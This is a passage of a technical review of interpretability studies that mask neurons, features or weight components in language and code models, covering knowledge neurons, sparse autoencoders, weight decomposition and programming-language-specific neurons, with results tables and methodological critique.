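Wilam masked random keys in OpenCoder for comparison, but Haider and colleagues did not. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that process audio, made two suitable comparisons. For every real mask, it drew 20 random masks from the remaining neurons, with the same number of neurons in each layer. For the eight masks with the largest effects, it also drew sets whose neurons were active about as often and as strongly as the real ones. The second comparison matters when researchers choose neurons by their activity, as Haider and colleagues did, because masking very active neurons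 might do more damage whatever they encode.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) includes a check that would help when the size of a mask is unknown. It masked more and more random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see when the damage would match that from masking the selected ones. The same check for numpy would show how many random keys must be masked to lower CodeGen-Mono's score after `np.` by 20 points.

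Even a good random control leaves a question open, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found with a small general model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Yavuz zeroed the 12 feed-forward neurons whose removal hurt most, which cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing the chosen neurons also carried over to new questions.

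He then replaced the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. So zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they stored anything about a particular capital.

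The numpy keys could likewise be active on most Python code, and so be necessary for completing `np.` without encoding anything about numpy. To test this, one could replace each key's response with the one it had on, say, a `torch.` line instead of with zero. If accuracy after `np.` stayed the same, the keys would be necessary but would not distinguish numpy from other libraries.

Yavuz's second experiment tested whether different sets of neurons can produce the same effect. He used two-step questions, such as one where The Lion King leads to Simba and then to Scar. In three small models, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question into the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, this changed the preferred answer from the second-step answer (Scar) to the first-step answer (Simba). Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of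 each group, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. So a successful intervention on one set of numpy keys would not rule out that other keys could do the same.

### Knowledge or word patterns

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in a handful of feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the probability of the right answer. Setting those neurons to zero lowered that probability but had little effect on the probabilities of other tokens.

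Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, such as the rule that English requires "those horses", not "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for plural words like "these" and "those", and another for the singular "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used. The neurons for grammar and for facts were in the same upper layers, which doesn't fit the idea that models handle syntax in lower layers and meaning in higher ones.

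Suppressing the neurons changed the probabilities, but rarely enough to make the wrong form more likely than the correct one. On the four kinds of sentence that Niu and colleagues report in detail, the edit overturned 2.0% to 5.2% of predictions. For facts, they cite tests by others in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and test set.

Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word. It can be used without a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with one. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which often resemble linguistic or factual categories but are not knowledge.

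They found similar limits for ROME, a method that edits the weights of a feed-forward layer. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome. But it still continued "Ottawa is" with "the capital of Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

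The point about weak effects applies less to the numpy keys, because Haider and colleagues measured accuracy, so the losses they report are changed predictions and not just lower probabilities. With the keys silenced, CodeGen-Mono lost a third of its correct answers after `np.`. But Dai and colleagues typically zeroed two to five neurons, and the numpy mask may have been thousands of times larger.

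The point about word patterns is harder to answer, since a model could complete `np.` with `array` just because the two often occur together. Haider and colleagues also chose the keys by searching for the string `np.`, so the keys could be tied to that spelling. A test like the toothache one could use a file that opens with `import numpy as xp`. If masking the keys made completions worse after `np.` but not after `xp.` or `numpy.`, the keys would hold a pattern about one alias. That may hardly matter for autocomplete, because most programmers write `np`, but it matters a great deal for replacing a retired function, because the replacement has to work however a file imports the library.

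### One fact, different neurons for different wordings

Niu and colleagues tested whether an edit carries over to synonyms. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neurons stay the same when a question is reworded. They located the knowledge neurons for several phrasings of each fact, then computed a consistency score by dividing the number of neurons found for at least two phrasings by the number found for any. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods.

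The 77% figure depends on the chosen threshold. Even the facts above it had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the search method, so most of the neurons found for them also belonged to a single phrasing. The erasure experiment is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the neuron lists alone. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing and scored the success of the erasure from 0 to 1. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the score was 0.34 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others. For the consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

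Zeroing the neurons for all the other phrasings at once raised the score on them from 0.04 to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated questions unaffected fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, more than doubled.

Haider and colleagues' numpy mask resembles this second approach. Any line with `np.` could qualify a key, so the mask collects keys from many contexts, such as plotting code, image code and unit tests. It should cover most ways programmers call numpy, but one would also expect it to reduce performance on other code. The experiment cannot show whether one group of keys serves all these contexts or each context has its own.

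Chen and colleagues also reduced the attention weights that were highest for a question. The activations of the question's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little, and the probability of the right answer fell too. They conclude that attention selects the neurons used to answer a question and does not store the answer. The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow, because weakening attention would silence the neurons whether or not its weights also store something about the fact.

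Their paper is partly a reply to critics such as Niu and colleagues, whom they cite. They accept that the original thesis is too simple, but they keep neurons as the unit of study and tie them to questions instead of facts. They also propose a better way to select neurons, favouring those whose scores are high on average across phrasings and vary little. With this method, erasing an inconsistent fact in Llama 3 8B scored 0.34 on the original phrasing and 0.30 on the others, and perplexity rose by only 9%. This partly answers the complaint that edits don't generalise, but not the argument that the neurons hold word patterns, since a pattern can cover several phrasings too. The facts were about people and places, and Chen and colleagues did not test code.

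### Zeroing part of a neuron's range

All these experiments switch a neuron off completely, which also removes any weaker responses that its strongest triggers don't show. For example, a key might respond to numpy calls with values around 4 and to lines about dates with values around 1. Its 50 strongest triggers would all be numpy lines, so a researcher would label it a numpy key, but zeroing it would also remove its response to dates.

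*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, the later study with the same lead author, proposes a narrower intervention. Haider and colleagues record a neuron's activations on texts about one concept and compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then set the activation to zero only when it falls between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. If the numpy responses in the example had a standard deviation of 0.4, the range would run from 3 to 5, and the intervention would leave the response to dates unchanged.

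They compared the two kinds of masking on classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. In Llama-3.2-3B, they masked the 30% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to one class. They then measured accuracy on that class and on the others, as well as perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 7.0 before masking.

| Texts | Method | Loss on the target class (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Perplexity |
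|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Whole neuron | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 |
| News | Range | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | Whole neuron | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.6 |
| Emotions | Range | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Whole neuron | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| Encyclopedia topics | Range | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 |

Range masking removed the target class just as thoroughly and did much less damage to general text prediction. But the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points, so it was far from precise in this model. It worked better in GPT-2, where it cut the loss on other encyclopedia topics from 15.4 points to 1.5.

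The difference probably comes from how much the ranges of different classes overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap exceeded one half in 76% of the comparisons between two emotions, although the paper describes it as limited. If a neuron responds to joy and anger with nearly the same values, no range of those values can separate the two emotions. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot fully separate concepts.

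These figures are hard to apply to the numpy experiment for two reasons. A feed-forward neuron with a ReLU-like activation function is at or near zero whenever it is inactive, so setting it to zero resembles its resting state. This study instead zeroed coordinates of the residual stream, which have no such resting state, so the intervention could be unusually harmful. The classes were also properties of a whole text, whereas after `np.` the model has to predict one function out of many.

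The same idea is easy to test on the code models, though. The test would need each key's responses to lines with `np.` and to a sample of other lines, not just its 50 strongest triggers. If the two sets of responses barely overlap, masking only the responses in the numpy range should keep most of the 20-point loss after `np.` and reduce the 3.4-point loss elsewhere. A key whose responses overlap heavily was probably never specific to numpy.

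## Units smaller than a neuron: sparse features and weight components

Range masking still treats the neuron as the unit of meaning. Many interpretability researchers suspect instead that a model represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many such patterns. This would explain polysemantic keys like those Haider and colleagues left out of their masks.

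### More concepts than neurons

Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 neurons (9,216 in each of 26 layers), and Google trained it on about two trillion tokens. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue that a model often holds more facts than it has neurons, so a neuron has to help store several. This works because few concepts matter at any one position. A line that calls numpy rarely also contains a date, so the model can represent the two with overlapping patterns of neurons and seldom confuse them. Researchers call this superposition.

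Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (2, 1) for a numpy call and (1, 2) for a date. Each neuron responds to both concepts, so the examples that trigger it would include both, and zeroing it would damage both. Weighted combinations of the two activations can still separate the concepts. The quantity (2x₁ − x₂)/3 is 1 for the numpy call and 0 for the date, and (2x₂ − x₁)/3 gives the reverse.

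Adding a third concept makes some activations ambiguous. If string formatting produces (3, 3), that activation could come from string formatting or from a numpy call and a date on the same line. If the three concepts rarely occur together, though, string formatting alone is usually the right guess.

A sparse autoencoder makes guesses of this kind for thousands of concepts at once. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, and it has two steps:

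a = ReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns the model's vector x into a longer vector a, with one entry for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the active features, each of which has its own direction, a row of W_dec. Training minimises a loss that *Follow the Features* (2026) writes as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_N|)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the input and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. *LangFIR* (2026) lists two common variants: Top-K keeps only the K largest entries of a, and JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

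For the two neurons above, an autoencoder could use three features: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for numpy calls, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for dates and ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/3 − 1) for string formatting. Their decoder directions would be (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), respectively.

| The line contains | Neurons | Numpy feature | Date feature | String feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a numpy call | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a date | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
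| string formatting | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a numpy call and a date | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is wrong even though the autoencoder reconstructs the vector perfectly. The sparsity penalty favours one active feature over two, so the autoencoder finds the description with the smallest penalty, which may not be the one the model uses.

### Features against neurons

Chen and colleagues, who had tested in a 2024 paper whether a model uses the same neurons when a question is reworded, later examined whether features are better units than neurons for studying how models store facts. They studied Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for which Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer. To ablate a feature, they encoded an activation, set the feature to zero, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it. They then measured the proportion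 by which the right answer's probability fell.

Ablating the most active features of the residual stream after a feed-forward layer removed about 85% of that probability. Ablating features of the feed-forward activations removed about a tenth less, and ablating neurons removed roughly half as much. Ablating a single residual-stream feature removed about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron.

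Features were also easier to describe. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicted when each unit would be active, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at about 0.6 for residual-stream features, four times the figure for neurons. Chen and colleagues also varied the share of 2,591 facts that came from five chosen relations. Features tied to these relations were inactive when the share was zero and grew more active as it rose. Neurons were active even at zero, and their activity hardly changed between 60% and 100%.

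The result for feed-forward activations, though slightly smaller, matters most for feed-forward storage, because removing a residual-stream feature cannot show whether attention or a feed-forward layer supplied the fact. The ablation also replaces the original vector with an imperfect copy. If the comparison was with the unmodified model, errors in the copy account for some of the lost probability. Running the model on the copy with no feature removed would show how much.

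Ye and colleagues called neurons nearly as interpretable as features, but they sampled neurons at random. Chen and colleagues scored units that were highly active on the facts they studied, so the two studies may not contradict each other.

### Features for wrong code

Sparse-autoencoder work on code has mostly studied errors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B short Python problems from a benchmark of 1,000. Each problem had a description and three test cases, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all three. They applied the Gemma Scope autoencoders to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and searched all 26 layers for features that differed between problems the model later solved and problems it failed.

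The model has not yet written any code at that token, so a feature active there must reflect the problem, such as its difficulty or an odd format, and not a mistake in the solution.

The best predictor of failure, a feature in layer 19, had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted failures that are real (0.703 here), with recall, the share of real failures that are predicted (0.985). The model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would give a precision of about 0.70 and an F1 of about 0.82. The instruction-tuned version passed 38.4%, and there the feature scored 0.772, against about 0.76 for always predicting failure. The feature's AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was about 0.6. The feature carries some signal but is a weak error detector, although Tahimic and Cheng call its error detection reliable and propose using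 it to flag code for review.

The paper also reports that F1 rose to 0.986 when the model sampled its answers more randomly. This could reflect robustness, as the paper suggests, but a detector that flagged every answer as wrong would get about the same score if the model failed about 97% of the problems at that setting.

The steering results are more informative. Tahimic and Cheng chose a feature in layer 16 that was active mostly on problems the model solved, and added its decoder direction, multiplied by 29, to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At a pass rate of 29.9%, the model would gain about 2.8 points and lose about 4.4, leaving it slightly worse overall.

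They then removed the same direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model lost 83.6% of its correct solutions, compared with 19.0% when they removed a feature unrelated to correctness. It wrote comments or nothing instead. The tokens the feature promotes most are spaces, tabs and comments. So the direction seems necessary for writing code at all, but this does not show that it represents correctness.

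In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of Java functions, one buggy and one repaired, through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B and read the residual stream after each block. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to detect bugs from the sparse features that differed most within pairs. They did not steer the models. The F1 score reached 0.89 on 90 bugs from GitHub (Gemma 2B), 0.76 on 488 bugs from the Defects4J collection (GPT-2 Small) and 0.67 on 162 artificial bugs (Gemma 2B).

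Half of these functions are buggy, so answering "buggy" every time scores 0.67. The 0.89 is well above that, but a fifth of the GitHub set is only about 36 functions. The features may not be about bugs. One printed example, in GPT-2 Small, is most active where a function builds a database address from pieces of text. The repaired function also builds one, and differs only in where it adds a slash.

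Models trained for code also have such features. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025) compared average feature activations on erroneous and correct lines in Code Llama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. All three models had features that were more active on erroneous lines across different tasks. Averages cannot distinguish a feature that responds to the error itself from one that responds to the kind of line where programmers and models often make mistakes.

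### Types, braces and what a feature can establish

For variable types, the evidence so far comes from probes. *Beyond Syntax*, by North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, found attention heads in each of Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B that attend from a variable's name back to its declared type in Python, Java and Go. A probe on the residual stream at the variable's name, after these heads, could read off the type. A probe trained on Llama's activations for Python code also scored 100% on Java and Go. Setting the heads to zero reduced that probe's accuracy on Python to 55%. The paper leaves sparse autoencoders on the feed-forward layers to future work, so its experiment shows that attention delivers the type but does not test what type information the feed-forward layers store.

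Sparse autoencoders find features for language constructs, but two autoencoders may not find the same ones. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) paired features from two autoencoders and used a GPT model to score how well their descriptions agreed. In a pair that scored 9 out of 10, both features respond around the point where a function's header ends and its body begins. In a pair that scored 5, one feature was described as responding to paired angle brackets and the other to keywords, method names and identifiers.

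The researcher also chooses the number of features, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the language model has. A larger autoencoder tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, an autoencoder with 9,216 features might have one for closing brackets, while one eight times as large might have separate features for closing brackets in HTML and in Java.

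*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes trained without labels, which fits how people use autoencoders on code. Reading or ablating a feature, like using a probe or a mask, doesn't show which weights put the information there. Training an autoencoder on one feed-forward layer's output would narrow down the possible weights, but a feature there could still depend on information that attention had moved to that position.

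### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take the weights apart instead of the activations. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, is a matrix whose entries are products of one number from u and one from v. For example, if u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). The term maps an input x to u·(v·x), so it responds to a single direction in the input and writes a single direction to the output. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the terms don't cover, and training keeps it small. There may be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

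A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues require that as few subcomponents as possible matter for any one input. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the method shrinks each subcomponent to some fraction between g and 1 of its full size and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays at full size, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.

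The method shrinks the unimportant subcomponents in random combinations and also searches for the most damaging combination it can find, which is a much harder test than the single masks in the numpy experiment. Only removing all of them at once would be too lenient, because two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one alone does harm.

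They applied it to their own four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters and was trained on a mixed collection of text called the Pile. After the method split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one token. When they varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, the method still used only 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer, used nearly all the features they were given. So the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

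### A bracket in markup

Given the text `< u , v`, the small model predicts `>` with probability 0.547. To do so, it has to carry information about the open angle bracket from the first token to the last. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents this prediction depends on and found 158.

Some of these subcomponents sit in attention output matrices, which convert the information gathered by a layer's heads into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. One in the model's second layer (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from 0) is active mainly while a left angle bracket is still open, or just after a backslash. Two in the next layer are active whenever any left delimiter is unclosed, especially an angle bracket, and eight more are active on or inside angle brackets and other markup. Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spread over several heads, so studying single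 heads, including the bracket-counting heads found elsewhere, would reveal only parts of them.

Others belong to feed-forward layers. The two with the strongest direct effect on `>` are in the output matrices of the last two feed-forward layers.

| Ablated from the full model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Feed-forward subcomponent, layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Feed-forward subcomponent, layer 3 | 0.158 |
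| Both feed-forward subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Attention output subcomponents, layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Attention output subcomponents, layer 2 | 0.02 |

The errors are more informative than the size of the losses. Without the two feed-forward subcomponents, the model gave more probability to other delimiters, such as a round bracket. It apparently still represented that something was open, but not which symbol closes it. Ablating the attention output subcomponents of layer 2 had a similar effect, raising the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. Without those of layer 1, the model's top prediction was the end of the text.

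I think attention and feed-forward weights split this task, with some overlap. Attention weights carry information about the open bracket and its type to the last position, and feed-forward weights do much of the computation that turns this information into a prediction of `>`. But the attention output weights also determine which vector represents "open angle bracket" at the last position, so they store part of the rule too. A weight subcomponent at least describes the model's parameters, unlike an activation feature, but ablating it can't show whether it stores the rule or passes on information the rule needs.

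Editing a subcomponent is a stronger test than deleting it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent of a feed-forward output matrix that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but barely active on other colons. When they replaced its output vector u with the direction of the token `o`, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A small add-on trained on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they picked an easy case.

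The method loses some of the model's performance. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute. The search for damaging combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so subcomponents rated unimportant can still matter together. Some subcomponents are also polysemantic, including one that is active on female names and in scientific text. People and language models name subcomponents by reading examples, as they do with neurons, so the labels carry the same risks.

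Scale is the larger obstacle for code, since the model is about 120 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. The bracket prompt is also closer to mathematical notation than to a program. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the table of token vectors, which the model uses at both its input and its output. The table has 50,277 vectors of length 768, or about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights. If training had placed part of the link between `np` and `array` in the vector for `np`, no subcomponent would contain it.

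## Neurons tied to one programming language

A whole programming language is easier to study than a numpy call or an open bracket, because every file is already labeled with its language. Researchers can run Go files and Java files through a model and compare what its neurons do, without reading trigger examples to come up with labels. Two groups have done this with Llama 3.1 8B, and both concluded that some neurons are specific to a single language. But they measured specificity differently, and the score that worked for one group failed when the other tried it.

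### Two scores

Kargaran and colleagues used a score called LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy, which Tianyi Tang and colleagues had proposed in 2024 for human languages. It starts from p(n, L), the proportion of positions in texts of language L at which neuron n is active. Dividing by the sum over all k languages turns these proportions into shares that add up to one:

q(n, L) = p(n, L) / (p(n, L₁) + p(n, L₂) + … + p(n, Lₖ))

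The score is the entropy of the shares:

LAPE(n) = −(q(n, L₁)·log q(n, L₁) + … + q(n, Lₖ)·log q(n, Lₖ))

A neuron active in only one language scores zero, and one equally active in all k languages scores log k, the maximum. Low-scoring neurons are therefore the candidates for being language-specific.

The shares don't show how often a neuron is active overall, so the method adds a second condition. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron must be active at more than 55.4% of positions in at least one language. Of the neurons that pass, the method keeps those whose entropy is in the lowest 1%. Because of the threshold, LAPE finds neurons that are active through much of a language's text and excludes most detectors of single words. A neuron like the one in Pythia-1B that responds to `return` only in Go would have an entropy near zero, but it would fail the threshold because `return` makes up a small part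 of any Go file.

Zhe Yin, Xiaodong Gu and Beijun Shen proposed a different score in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, the Programming Language Specialization score, or PLS:

PLS(n, L) = the average, over code samples s in L, of |a(s)| · |∂Loss(s)/∂a(s)|

Here a(s) is the neuron's activation on the sample, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the sample's tokens. Multiplying the activation by the gradient, ∂Loss/∂a, gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. For example, with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.1, the loss would rise by about 0.2. The absolute values discard the sign, so a neuron whose removal would improve predictions can score as high as one whose removal would harm them.

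Yin and colleagues count a neuron as specific to a language if its score exceeds a minimum in at least one language, its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second highest, and it ranks in the top 1% of neurons by highest score.

### Two neurons on which the scores disagree

Take two made-up neurons and three languages. Both neurons have an activation of 2 when they are active and 0 otherwise.

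| | Go | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: positions active | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Neuron A: gradient | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Neuron A: PLS | 0.0012 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| Neuron B: positions active | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neuron B: gradient | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neuron B: PLS | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Neuron A has activity shares of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which give an entropy of 0.37. Neuron B has three equal shares, which give the maximum entropy of 1.10. LAPE would select A as a Go neuron because its entropy is low, and would not select B.

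PLS would probably do the opposite. Neuron A easily passes the 1.5 test because its Go score is 20 times its scores for the other languages, but that score is a hundredth of B's and would rank far down the list. A detects Go, but the model hardly uses it. Neuron B is active in every language, and Go predictions depend on it five times as much as predictions in the other languages do.

PLS has its own weakness because it compares raw scores across languages. If every neuron's gradients were 1.6 times as large on Python samples as on other samples, a neuron that matters equally to all languages would pass the 1.5 test as a Python neuron. Something like this may have happened in Llama 3.1 8B, where Yin and colleagues found 4,656 units specific to Python and only 315 specific to Go. They attribute the imbalance to Python producing stronger activations. If that is the cause, dividing each language's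 scores by that language's average would have removed the imbalance.

Both scores also depend on which languages are compared. Yin and colleagues compared five languages, none of them C#. A neuron used for both Java and C# could look specific to Java in their comparison but not in one that includes C#.

### Masking by activity

Kargaran and colleagues used up to 50,000 GitHub files in each of 11 languages (C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust) and up to 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. The default LAPE settings select more neurons for some languages than for others, so they chose the average number, about 400, for each language. This is less than 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They set these neurons to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose in each language.

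In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons usually raised perplexity more in that language than in others, and removing more neurons mostly widened the gap. For Java and C#, and to some extent C++ and HTML, perplexity in other languages rose nearly as much. Java and C# are also the languages whose code snippets the model represents most similarly to those of other languages, which fits the idea that they share neurons with other languages.

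The method failed almost entirely in CodeLlama 7B. Removing a programming language's neurons barely changed perplexity, and removing more than 12,500 sometimes raised perplexity more for other languages than for the target. English was the only language with clearly separate neurons.

Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's training led its programming languages to share neurons. Meta started from Llama 2, a general model, and trained it further on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, whereas Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of general text and code. But the two models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish the cause, and Kargaran and colleagues say that tests on other models would be needed to confirm it.

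Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22 (both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0). Each language has its own list of neurons, and a neuron can appear on several lists. Neurons on only one programming language's list were mostly in the top layers, 29 to 31, and Llama 3.1 had more of these than CodeLlama. *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2023) found a similar pattern for human languages, with the most language-specific behaviour in the layers closest to the input and output.

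Kargaran and colleagues suggest that the top layers explain the difference between the models. Near the output, the model has to choose a token, and a neuron there that serves only Rust can be removed without harming anything else. If a language has no such neurons, any set chosen for it will include shared ones. The explanation is plausible, but they removed all the neurons on each language's list at once, so the result does not show that the exclusive neurons caused the damage. Removing the exclusive neurons separately would test this.

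### Masking by estimated effect

Yin and colleagues applied PLS for C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that Alibaba trained for code. They set the selected units to zero and had the models write programs for HumanEval-X, a benchmark with the same 164 problems in each language. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all the tests, a measure called pass@3. For comparison, they also set an equal number of random units to zero.

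The table gives pass@3, in percent, in the language whose units they removed.

| Model | Language | Units removed | Before | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | C++ | 2,290 | 47.56 | 6.71 | 31.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Java | 1,008 | 49.39 | 27.44 | 51.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Python | 4,656 | 46.34 | 7.93 | 37.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Go | 315 | 34.76 | 4.27 | 32.93 |
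| Llama 3.1 8B | JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.85 | 23.17 | 40.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | 1,931 | 79.27 | 40.24 | 73.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Java | 1,809 | 76.83 | 40.24 | 71.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Python | 9,400 | 76.83 | 43.90 | 54.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Go | 6,110 | 71.34 | 4.27 | 57.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.17 | 79.87 | 94.51 |

In every row, removing the selected units did more damage than removing random ones. The most striking result is for Go in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing 315 units (0.023% of the total) cut the number of solved problems from 57 to 7, while Python fell only from 76 to 73 and Java did not change. Removing 315 random units lowered the Go count by three. The Go result is much stronger evidence of specificity than any result in the numpy experiment, where the masks may have covered thousands of keys and also damaged other code.

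What the model lost is less clear. A program passes only if all of it works, and Go's compiler rejects a program for a single unused variable or import. The 315 units could store much of the model's knowledge of Go, or only one pattern that every Go program needs. The model might also have switched to another language partway through a program. Sorting the failed programs into compile errors, wrong answers and code in the wrong language would show which of these happened.

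### Side effects on related languages

Some of the units selected for one language also mattered for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Python units cut the number of JavaScript problems solved from 67 to 15, almost as large a drop as in Python (from 76 to 13). Removing the same number of random units left JavaScript at 61. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python units lowered the JavaScript score by only two problems of 161. That score started near the maximum, which might hide moderate damage, but it could still fall, since removing random units lowered it to 82%.

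Yin and colleagues conclude that the two models encode the languages in fundamentally different ways, but PLS may instead have sorted the units differently. If Python scores were inflated in Llama 3.1 8B, its list of 4,656 Python units would include many that are also important to JavaScript. Removing the 1,148 JavaScript units did not hurt Python, whose score rose from 76 problems to 82. This gain is too small to support Yin and colleagues' view that the languages compete, since removing 315 random units raised Java's score by seven problems.

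C++ and Java share much of their syntax, and removing the C++ units hurt Java in both models. The number of Java problems solved fell from 81 to 52 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 126 to 96 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The effect of removing random units explains less than half of this loss in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly any in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Removing the Java units reduced the number of C++ problems solved by only 9% in the smaller model and 6% in the larger. In the larger model, removing the C++ units also reduced the number of problems solved in every other language by at least 10%.

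Yin and colleagues also collected the units that were highly active in all five languages, 12,087 in Llama 3.1 8B and 27,086 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without them, neither model solved any problem in any language. They take this as confirmation that the units encode universal programming constructs, but a model that could no longer write coherent text of any kind would also score zero. Many of the most active units may keep the whole network in its normal range, like the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B. Testing the damaged models on ordinary English would help distinguish these explanations.

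### How much damage random units do

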